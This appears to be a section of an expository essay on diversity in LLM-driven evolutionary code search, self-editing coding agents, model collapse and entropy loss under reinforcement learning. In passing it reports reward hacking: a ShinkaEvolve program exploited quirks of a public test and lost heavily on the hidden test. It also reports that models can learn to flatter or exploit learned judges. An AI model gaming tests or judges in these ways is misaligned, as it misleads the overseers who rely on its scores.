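Fitness sharing divides each program's score by the number of similar programs in the pool, including itself. Suppose nine programs use one method and score 10 each, while a tenth uses a different method and scores 6. If programs are chosen for rewriting in proportion to their scores, the tenth is chosen about 6% of the time (6/96). With fitness sharing, each of the nine has a score of 10/9, and the tenth is chosen 37.5% of the time (6/16). The drawbacks are that more than a third of the rewrites go to a method that may never catch up, and that someone has to define "similar".

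Islands are separate archives that exchange programs only occasionally, much as Derex and Boyd's pairs of players did. If four islands divide 1,000 trials equally, each has 250, which leaves fewer trials for refining what it finds.

A MAP-Elites grid sorts programs by features other than their score, such as length and complexity, and keeps the best program in each cell. A long program therefore doesn't displace a short one, even if it scores higher. But if the grid has 100 full cells and each is equally likely to supply the next program to rewrite, only 1% of rewrites start from the best program overall. The grid also preserves only differences in the features its designer chose.

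Restarts free a search from a poor starting point. FunSearch periodically clears the worse half of its islands and restarts each one from the best program on a surviving island. This ends some lines of search early, and the restarted islands begin with programs similar to those on the surviving islands. Restarting from scratch avoids this similarity but repeats all the early work.

Many systems combine several of these methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested an island-based system by removing its components one at a time and found that no single component was enough for the system's best results.

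### What a model writes when nothing selects

An archive can't preserve variety that the model never produces. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) measures how much variety language models produce by themselves. Gurkan and colleagues gave models short programs that steer an agent around a grid, had them make 300 rewrites in a row, and accepted every valid rewrite, whatever its quality. They counted distinct programs and distinct structures, where a structure is what remains of a program after details such as which way to turn are blanked out.

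The experiment tested 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The median chain visited about ten structures, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. Most chains found nearly all their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps, then cycled among a few programs, often just two. A traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code visited about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain.

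Gurkan and colleagues then ran four of the instructions 30 times each:

| What the instruction asked for | Average distinct programs | Average distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

The model made small changes because it was asked to, but 300 of them could have added up to a large one. Instead, they kept leading back to the same few programs. The top row is encouraging for homogeneous pools because one model produced about as much variety as random mutation when given a different sentence in its instructions. But similar-sounding instructions often had very different effects, so developers would have to test them.

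Seven models also differed widely in how many programs and structures they produced. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction, so the exact ranking is uncertain. They also used a tiny artificial language, and models may vary their code more in a language such as Python.

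### One model or four

Different models may lead a search to different programs. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer memory. The study kept the programs in a MAP-Elites grid, arranged by how much memory each one touched and by its length multiplied by its survival time.

One setup gave a single model 250 calls per round. The others gave four nodes 62 calls each, using either four copies of one model or four different models: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After every round, each node sent its best program to each of the others, where it became an opponent and could fill an empty cell in that node's grid. Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four grids at the end.

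| | Share of cells filled | Sum of scores over all cells |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one node | 63.0% | 20.5 |
| One model, four nodes | 59.0% | 29.9 |
| Four models, four nodes | 80.6% | 45.9 |

Four copies filled slightly fewer cells than a single node did, so the extra coverage came from mixing models, not from running several searches at once. The summed scores are weaker evidence because a program's score depends on its opponents. Donaghy and Rastogi also contradict themselves on this measure, since the caption to their chart puts the four copies ahead of the four different models.

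The case for mixing is weaker if a developer only wants one excellent program. Donaghy and Rastogi tested each node's best program against human-written ones. In the mixed group, Sonnet's node beat or tied 85% of them, compared with 82.5% for a node in a group of four Sonnets and 77.5% for Sonnet alone. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 10 points in both groups. The other three nodes in the mixed group reached 70% to 77%, so its average node did worse than a node in the all-Sonnet group. Still, the mixed group's best program matched the all-Sonnet group's with a quarter as many calls to Sonnet.

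AlphaEvolve uses a narrower mixture, pairing a smaller and a larger model from one family. Its developers wanted to balance the number of attempts against their quality, whereas Donaghy and Rastogi wanted models that behave differently.

### Islands that became one

Islands can lose their separation if they exchange programs too often. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, compared four searches on the circle-packing problem, each using DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1,000 program evaluations. They based their diversity measure on differences in the programs' text.

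| | Best sum of radii | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two islands, frequent exchange | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two islands, no exchange | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

The two islands became nearly identical when they exchanged programs often. When they exchanged none, they stayed different, but only one of them contributed to the final set of best programs. A single population did better than both arrangements, probably because it could spend all 1,000 evaluations on one search.

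EvoDiverse, which Wang and colleagues designed, uses a "cold" pool that selects harshly and a "hot" pool that selects leniently. If h is a program's error, its chance of selection is proportional to e^(−βh), and the cold pool has the larger β. The system occasionally proposes to swap a cold program with error h₁ for a hot one with error h₂, and accepts with this probability:

A = min{1, exp[−ξ(β₁ − β₂)(h₂ − h₁)]}

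β₁ and β₂ are the selection strengths of the cold and hot pools, and the system adjusts ξ to keep swaps at a steady rate. The swap always happens if the hot program is better, and happens 37% of the time if it is worse by enough to make the exponent −1. Good programs therefore tend to move to the cold pool, which refines them, while weaker ones get more time in the hot pool instead of disappearing.

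The results for molecules were less clear. In a search for molecules likely to block the protein GSK3β, two isolated populations had a better average top-ten score (0.85) than EvoDiverse (0.82). For another protein, JNK3, EvoDiverse was slightly ahead, at 0.74 to 0.71. When the task was to recover scientific equations, EvoDiverse found the most accurate single equation in all four fields that Wang and colleagues tested.

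### How much diversity is enough?

Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *T-GADE*, made diversity adjustable. Their system chooses survivors to minimize

F = ⟨E⟩ − T × H

where ⟨E⟩ is the survivors' average error, H measures how differently they behave, and T sets how much diversity counts. The task was bin packing, which means fitting a stream of items into as few bins as possible. They measured the result as the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. Each run kept eight programs and used about 3,200 model calls.

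In one version, selection could keep several copies of the same program. With T at zero, copies of the best program filled all eight places, and the median excess was 0.614%. Raising T to 0.001 cut the median excess to 0.548% and gave a better result in all ten paired runs. At that setting, about half of the new records came from parents other than the best available, compared with 3% at zero. On problems the search had not seen, this small amount of diversity gave a better result in nine of ten pairs, but this was not statistically significant after Ogawa and Mori corrected for testing several settings.

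The other version allowed only one program for each score, which already ruled out a pool of copies. In this version, the best of the seven values of T was zero, with a median excess of 0.508%. The highest value did worse than that in all ten pairs. Diversity seems to have helped mainly by preventing a complete collapse.

Spending half the calls on repairing each new program helped more than either of those changes. In Ogawa and Mori's experiment, the median excess after 400 calls was 0.84% with repairs and 3.91% for the same search without them. The repairing model also received expert notes on bin packing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refinement versus exploration.

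Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, found a similar pattern in three existing systems. They changed each one to favor parent programs that did well on different examples, and all three got better at planning deliveries. The largest gain, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, was in a system that tended to keep elaborating a narrow set of programs.

### Repeated sampling as a rival

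Elaborate systems often don't beat simple ones on the same budget. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. One samples many programs from a model and keeps the best. The other generates programs in batches, prompting the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score.

With $20 for each method, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls among three sizes of Gemini 2.5. One strong model without selection thus did about as well as a mixture of models with selection. But Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have decided several of the comparisons.

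Results were similar on other tasks. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. The batch method also beat a specialized evolutionary system in six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, but independent sampling beat it in only two. Seeing earlier attempts apparently matters more on long engineering tasks.

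*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that these two methods do worse than evolution on three other kinds of problem. But the replacement it proposes is also simple, so the result gives little support for complicated archives.

Evolution's advantage over random search grows as good solutions become rarer. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) searched for words to delete from a language model's instructions to make it more accurate. Greedy searches that considered the words in different orders got stuck on different instructions, some much better than others. They then compared random and evolutionary search, each with 1,000 distinct candidates. As they made good instructions rarer by starting from longer ones, random search's success rate fell toward zero relative to evolution's. Similarly, in the invented example, writing from scratch needs ten times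 as many attempts as greedy rewriting when each improvement has a 1 in 20 chance, but no more attempts when the chance is 1 in 2.

### Stalled runs and what restarted them

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full records of 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four evolutionary systems, five models and 16 tasks. It calls the typical progress curve "jackpot-then-flat", meaning a few large gains followed by no further improvement. The median run found its best program about halfway through on contest problems and three quarters of the way through on mathematical ones.

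These curves resemble the plateaus and jumps described in evolutionary theory, but a flat stretch of 25 or 50 iterations is too short to show that a search has permanently stopped improving. The winning programs were typically only four to six rewrites away from the starting program, so it makes sense that repeated sampling often performs about as well.

About 30% of the lines that models added during the searches were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Some of this repetition may be useful, as when a model reverses a bad change, but it fits Gurkan and colleagues' finding that models tend to return to what they have already tried. Most edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that added an outside software library, changed the program's overall design or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score.

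A rising score can also be misleading, because the program may be exploiting quirks of the test. On one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve's program improved on the public test but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden one.

Some stalled searches have started improving again after someone changed the resources available to them. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that 100 iterations of evolution alone raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797. Adding a system that researched outside ideas and could implement them across several files produced clearly larger gains. The new system also had a separate agent for fixing bugs, so the outside ideas may not explain all of the improvement.

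Reformulating the problem can help even more. For one mathematical bound, where lower is better, the published figure was 0.3523, and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried reached 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem by hand to cover a larger class of functions, and all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the one from search alone. This reformulation resembles a breakthrough that opens new slots to fill, although people supplied it.

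Islands can also share programs only when their progress stalls. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives each island its own family of methods for transforming data. When an island's recent progress levels off, a language model combines one of that island's programs with one from another, favoring islands whose programs have helped before. This avoids the difficulty with Zollman's delayed sharing, where the time of the exchange had to be chosen in advance.

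### An agent that edits its own code

Most of the systems so far are search loops, like Autoresearch. They improve programs, but not the model or the procedure that rewrites them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system whose archived programs are coding agents. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the new system tests each change instead.

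The system began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it chose an agent from the archive, and that agent studied records of its performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The modified agent then took a coding test. It joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few descendants were the most likely to become parents.

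After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed and tested them on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
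| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak baseline because it kept building on its latest agent even after a harmful change. Just returning to the best agent would have helped. The greedy version did this, so it is a better test of whether variety matters. It scored about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot, where 8 points is only four tasks out of 50.

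The full system scored similarly in three repeated Polyglot runs, averaging 40.7%, so its result was probably not due to chance. But its best agent scored 30.7% on the complete Polyglot test instead of 38%. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores probably exaggerated the gain.

The history of the best SWE-bench agent shows how variety could have helped. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but later changes to each produced a better agent than any before it. A search that only modified its best agent would probably have abandoned both lines.

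In one version in the table, the original agent makes every modification, which separates the effect of recursion from that of ordinary search. Its agents still improved, but the gains soon tapered off, and it finished 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench. In the full system, where agents edit themselves, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing. The figure was also 32.5% for the version without an archive, although its agents did edit themselves. Self-editing therefore seems to have helped only when the system could return to earlier agents after a bad change.

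Some of the improvements also worked with other language models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the final SWE-bench agent's code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent's code. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about one point when they switched it to either of two Claude models, so how much copied code helps can depend on the model that uses it.

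Later systems make more of the process adjustable. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), so a weak agent can remain a parent if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its rules for choosing parents and keeping agents, but Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes modifications.

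A varied set of improvers may also work better than the best single one. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a group of coding agents that share one underlying system but evolve different guidance and skills as they work on a program. With the same amount of text to read and write, the evolving group outperformed both the original agent and the best single agent that evolution had produced. Since the agents shared the same underlying system, the benefit must have come from differences in their guidance and skills, or from continuing to change them during the search.

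The language model's weights stay fixed in all these agents, which limits how much they can improve through better instructions and tools. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* discusses two systems, EvoTune and TTT-Discover, that remove this limit by training the model on what the search finds. This training can improve later proposals, but it can also make them more alike.

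## What happens when models train on their own and each other's outputs

Developers train models on a pool's outputs in two main ways. In the first, a model learns to imitate text that earlier models wrote. In the second, reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Both can make outputs less varied, but for different reasons.

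### How rare content disappears

Suppose 100 documents describe ways of solving a problem, and only one describes a certain rare method. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, each with a 1% chance of describing the rare method. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them describes it. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new documents, the method will be absent from its training data and from that of every later model in the chain. The method can also disappear in a later round, and the total chance of losing it within ten rounds is more than 80%.

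Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a formula for the average loss. Their measure of diversity, V, is the chance that two randomly picked documents describe different methods. If each model writes N documents, the expected diversity in the next round is:

E[V(t+1)] = (1 − 1/N) × V(t)

Robertson's livestock lose variation in the same way, with 2N copies of each gene in place of N documents. Half of V disappears in about 69 rounds with 100 documents, and in about 690,000 rounds with a million. But V mostly reflects the common methods, so rare ones can disappear while V barely changes. Even with a million documents, a method that appears in only one of them has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round.

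In model collapse, models that train repeatedly on model outputs lose rare content and then quality. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, in which they retrained a small language model, OPT-125m, on its own text. They attributed collapse to three kinds of error: each sample is finite, the model can't represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best possible fit. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the two stages they distinguished: a model first loses rare content (early collapse), and then its outputs become narrow and no longer resemble the original data (late collapse).

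### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the 100-document example, each round's outputs replace all the earlier data. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to Shumailov's result by arguing that the damage stays limited if developers keep the old data and add the new outputs to it.

A simpler task shows why. Each model estimates an average from n data points, then generates n new points around its estimate. Every new batch adds a random error with variance σ²/n. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after ten rounds the variance is about ten times as large. If developers keep all the data, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its error moves the average a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much variance. The total is then:

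σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) < 1.65 σ²/n

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a similar limit for batches of any size. The expected squared error never exceeds twice its starting value, however much generated data developers add.

A limited error is still an error, and generated data can't remove it. Turgeman and Tirer therefore also let some real data into each batch, without telling the model which points are real. They prove that the estimates approach the truth if and only if this sum grows without limit:

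Σ r(t) × n(t) / N(t+1) = ∞

Here r(t) is the share of real data in the batch added in round t, n(t) is the size of that batch, and N(t+1) is the size of the data set afterwards. With equal batches, n(t)/N(t+1) shrinks roughly as 1/t. A constant real share of 1% is enough for the estimates to reach the truth, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the real share also shrinks as 1/t, the terms r(t)n(t)/N(t+1) shrink as 1/t², their sum levels off, and the estimates never reach the truth.

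A pool can have enough real data to avoid collapse and still improve very slowly. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error eventually halves whenever the number of rounds doubles, which is the best possible rate. If a smaller share r is real, the squared error after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−2r). To halve it, the total number of rounds must grow 32-fold when 10% of each batch is real, and about a quadrillion-fold when 1% is. A pool with only 1% real data therefore avoids collapse in theory but stalls in practice.

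### Where the collapse dispute stands in 2026

Few people dispute that replacing all real data with synthetic data is harmful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this leads to collapse in a similar statistical model, and adds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. People disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, after which recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress.

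These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the papers define collapse differently. Turgeman and Tirer ask whether the error eventually reaches zero. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether adding more data continues to help. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. A model whose data is 1% real can have an error that eventually reaches zero and still count as collapsed under this last definition, however long training continues.

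*Model Collapse Won't Happen* (Gwern, 2022), which predates the *Nature* paper, makes a practical case against collapse, arguing that old data sets remain available, that people mostly share the better outputs, and that recognizing a good output is easier than making one. Gwern also expects models to learn a consistent mistake, such as badly drawn hands, as a style they can avoid on request. Leading models have kept improving since then, as he expected. But his point about mistakes applies only to errors that someone can see. A missing method leaves nothing in the text to recognize, so preserving it depends on the old data.

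### Why reinforcement learning makes outputs more alike

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its choices:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each choice. H is zero when the model always makes the same choice.

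Suppose a model uses method A in 80% of its attempts and method B in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.50 (with natural logarithms). A succeeds 60% of the time and B 30%. If training multiplies each method's probability by its success rate and rescales, A's share rises to 89% and entropy falls to 0.35. If the success rates are swapped, B's share rises to 33% and entropy rises to 0.64.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that entropy falls when the choices a model is already likely to make earn above-average rewards, and rises when its rare choices do. As in Price's equation, the change depends on a covariance, here between a choice's probability and how far its reward is above or below average. A competent model's likely choices usually work, so the covariance stays mostly positive and entropy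 keeps falling.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. When they did nothing to protect entropy, accuracy (R) followed a simple curve:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when entropy falls to zero. For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1 and 50% at zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

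The fit alone doesn't show that lost entropy causes the plateau, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports conflicting findings on whether entropy directly affects performance. Cui and colleagues offer better evidence from a second experiment that restricted the updates that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary in a training library's documentation, average accuracy across seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. Developers can therefore raise the ceiling of b − a by changing how they train the model.

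Other training choices affect how fast entropy falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three: how far one update can move the model, whether it learns from attempts by an older version of itself, and how diverse its training problems are. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), sampling more randomly during training lowered accuracy at first but led to larger gains later.

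### Does training remove solutions the model already had?

A model can become more accurate on average while solving fewer problems. Suppose it solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But the original model had a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model has no chance.

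*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but their base models (the versions before this training) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Results were similar on programming and visual problems. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

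Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. For each model, Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems it solved in one test and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Entropy explains only part of the result. When they made the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems at large k. Distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

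*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and training samples eight attempts per problem, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail. Training then has no success to reinforce, while updates on other problems can still make the model lose the rare solution. The proposed remedy reinforces successes where they are common enough and keeps the model close to its original behavior on problems where it risks losing rare solutions. In a test on 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary training lost.

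Yue and colleagues went further and concluded, on weaker evidence, that the training they studied adds no new reasoning ability. They compared the likelihood of the two models' answers on only two problems, and they tested particular training runs, so they can't rule out that longer or better-designed runs would do more. In the Skywork report, test performance kept rising through training when developers held entropy above a target. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

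A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually starting with easier ones. Suppose a problem needs two steps and a model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts, so it solves the whole problem once in a million. Training directly on the whole problem will almost never produce a success. If the model first practices the first step until it succeeds half the time, it will solve the whole problem once in 2,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. The base model could already solve the problem once in a million attempts, so whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts are considered reasonable.

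The safer conclusion for a pool is that developers should keep the base model. They can use the trained model for the first attempts at a problem and its base for later ones, much as the developer in the five-family example switched models after 14 failures.

### An experiment with one, two, four and sixteen models

Both loops look different when several models learn from one another. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether dividing a fixed amount of data among more models slows collapse.

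They used two small language models, OPT-125m and the smallest GPT-2, each with about 125 million parameters. The training data was 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. All the models in a group began as identical copies, and each trained on a separate, equal share of the text.

Each model then read 128-token passages from its original share and wrote a 128-token continuation of each. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the models, and trained the models again. They ran ten rounds of retraining and, after each one, measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text that the models had not seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

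To measure diversity, they borrowed the Hill–Shannon index from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ wₘ ln wₘ)

Here wₘ is the weight of model m in the group. With equal weights, D equals the number of models, so 16 models give D = 16 however similar they are.

The single model started best, because it had the most data, but its perplexity soon rose sharply. The group of 16 started worst and improved over time. The table shows which group had the lowest average perplexity up to a given round.

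| Model | Rounds counted | Best number of models |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Up to 3 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | Up to 2 | 1 |
| OPT-125m and GPT-2 | 10 | 4 |
| OPT-350m and GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 16 |

The best number of models never fell as the number of rounds increased, and for OPT-125m it was still rising when Hodel and West extended the experiment to 20 rounds. They averaged over all rounds, so the larger groups' poor early results count against them even at the end. The last row shows that diversity helped more with larger models, of about 350 million parameters, which collapsed faster than smaller ones when alone or in pairs.

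Hodel and West also replaced 10% of the generated text with real text in every round. This helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but it barely changed the best number of models. Making outputs more random also had little effect on the best number, though the highest setting made the more diverse groups much worse.

The main experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of how much data each model gets. Once the generated text is bad enough, a model may do better because it trains on less of it. Three smaller comparisons help rule out this explanation. An OPT model paired with a GPT-2 model did better than two models of the same kind trained on the same text. Two models trained on different halves of the data also did better than two trained on the same half, although the first pair had seen twice as much text in total. Increasing the number of similar models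 did not by itself prevent collapse.

Hodel and West's explanation is that training helps when the new data is closer to the truth than the model is. A model's own output is about as far from the truth as the model itself, so training on it helps little. When two models have made different errors, their combined output can be closer to the truth than either model. Hodel and West proposed this after seeing the results, and it is still a hypothesis.

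### What such small models can show about large ones

The experiment supports the idea that a uniform pool leads early and falls behind later, a pattern that could also hold for much larger systems. It is less useful for predicting when a uniform pool of such systems would fall behind. Hodel and West estimate that leading models have trillions of parameters and training data about a million times larger than Wikitext2. Developers of leading models also keep real data, filter generated text and reward correct answers, while at least 90% of the experiment's training text after the first round was unfiltered model output.

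The test also measures only how well the models preserve what Wikipedia contained at the start. No group could discover anything, so the experiment tests only forgetting, which is one way a self-improvement loop can stall. The single model's early lead came from having more data, not from sharing improvements. A frontier developer that trained 16 separate models on a fixed budget would face the same disadvantage, since each model would get a sixteenth of the compute.

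### What outside checks add

In reinforcement learning, the checker steers training toward correct answers, which imitation alone does not do. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and trains on all its answers, it learns to be right 60% of the time. If a program first removes the wrong answers, the remaining data is more accurate than the model's usual output. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines such filtering with keeping the data from earlier rounds. In each round, the model proposes new questions, a trusted labeler supplies the answers, and developers retrain the original base model on all the verified data so far. Restarting from the base model keeps one round's training errors from carrying over directly in the weights.

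A checker's accuracy matters most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, 1,000 attempts yield 600 right answers and 8 accepted wrong ones. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts yield 10 right answers and about 20 accepted wrong ones, so about two thirds of the new training data is wrong. As a pool of models moves on to harder problems, a checker that used to be good enough can start to accept more wrong answers than right ones.

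Different fields offer very different checks:

- A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. It can't tell whether the theorem is interesting.
- Code tests are fast and give consistent results, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to test.
- Experiments can reveal facts that no model in the pool knew. They are often slow, and the results are noisy.
- Fresh data from people or instruments can bring back rare content that earlier rounds lost, provided that the new sample includes it.

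Chen and colleagues rank such signals from formal verifiers down to a model's own opinion of its work, and find that the most convincing self-improvement occurs near the top. One reason, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, is that a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a learned judge, whereas flattery doesn't work on a program that runs tests. According to the guide, though, open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked by such a program.

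Self-criticism is a weak substitute, and it can also make outputs more alike. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. When the models revised a draft, they mostly improved fluency and style, and they pulled the text toward their own way of writing instead of correcting its errors.

None of these checks preserves variety by itself. A proof checker accepts a hundred copies of one proof just as it accepts a hundred different proofs, and Cui and colleagues saw entropy collapse in mathematics and programming, where checks are strongest. A pool therefore needs a reliable check to select improvements and some other way to keep producing different candidates, such as an archive, a retained base model or several separately trained models.

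### Can a closed loop keep improving?

Some theorists argue that a system learning only from itself must stop improving. Zenil and colleagues start from the standard training objective. If a successor R learns to imitate text from a model Q, its expected loss is:

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q's text, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are identical. By this measure, the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q, and any departure from Q counts as an error, even if it makes the model better.

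The proof is sound, but it applies only to imitation. Selecting outputs with a game's rules, a test or a proof checker changes the objective. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess and Go determined who had won.

A second argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a system knows about some unknown fact M only through its data D and background knowledge B, then its output Y can't contain more information about M than they do:

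I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

A sealed pool can't learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless its existing data already implies it. But the theorem doesn't limit how much a pool can work out from the data it has. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. If the list has 1,024 positions, it contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. Someone who has checked only half of the positions has learned 5.5 bits on average and can get the remaining information by checking the rest. Mathematics and algorithm design largely involve working out what is already implied by known information, so a pool could improve at them for a long time without new data. Biology depends much more on measurements.

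In Hodel and West's main experiment, the 16 models together began with the same text as the single model, so by the inequality, their later advantage can't come from having more information. The 16 models must have lost less of it or used it better. Models trained on different data could also bring in more information, but only until they have exchanged everything useful.

Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's title that self-improvement is "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". They define that term broadly as building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models, and a neural network that does this counts. AI systems that write and test programs already do some of it. Their strongest point is that a self-improvement loop needs some standard of success other than agreement with itself.

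*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests a different barrier, which is that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement requires a system that can simulate its own workings and predict the effects of changing them. The paper draws an analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. It proves that programs with this ability to simulate themselves can exist, and also that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement.

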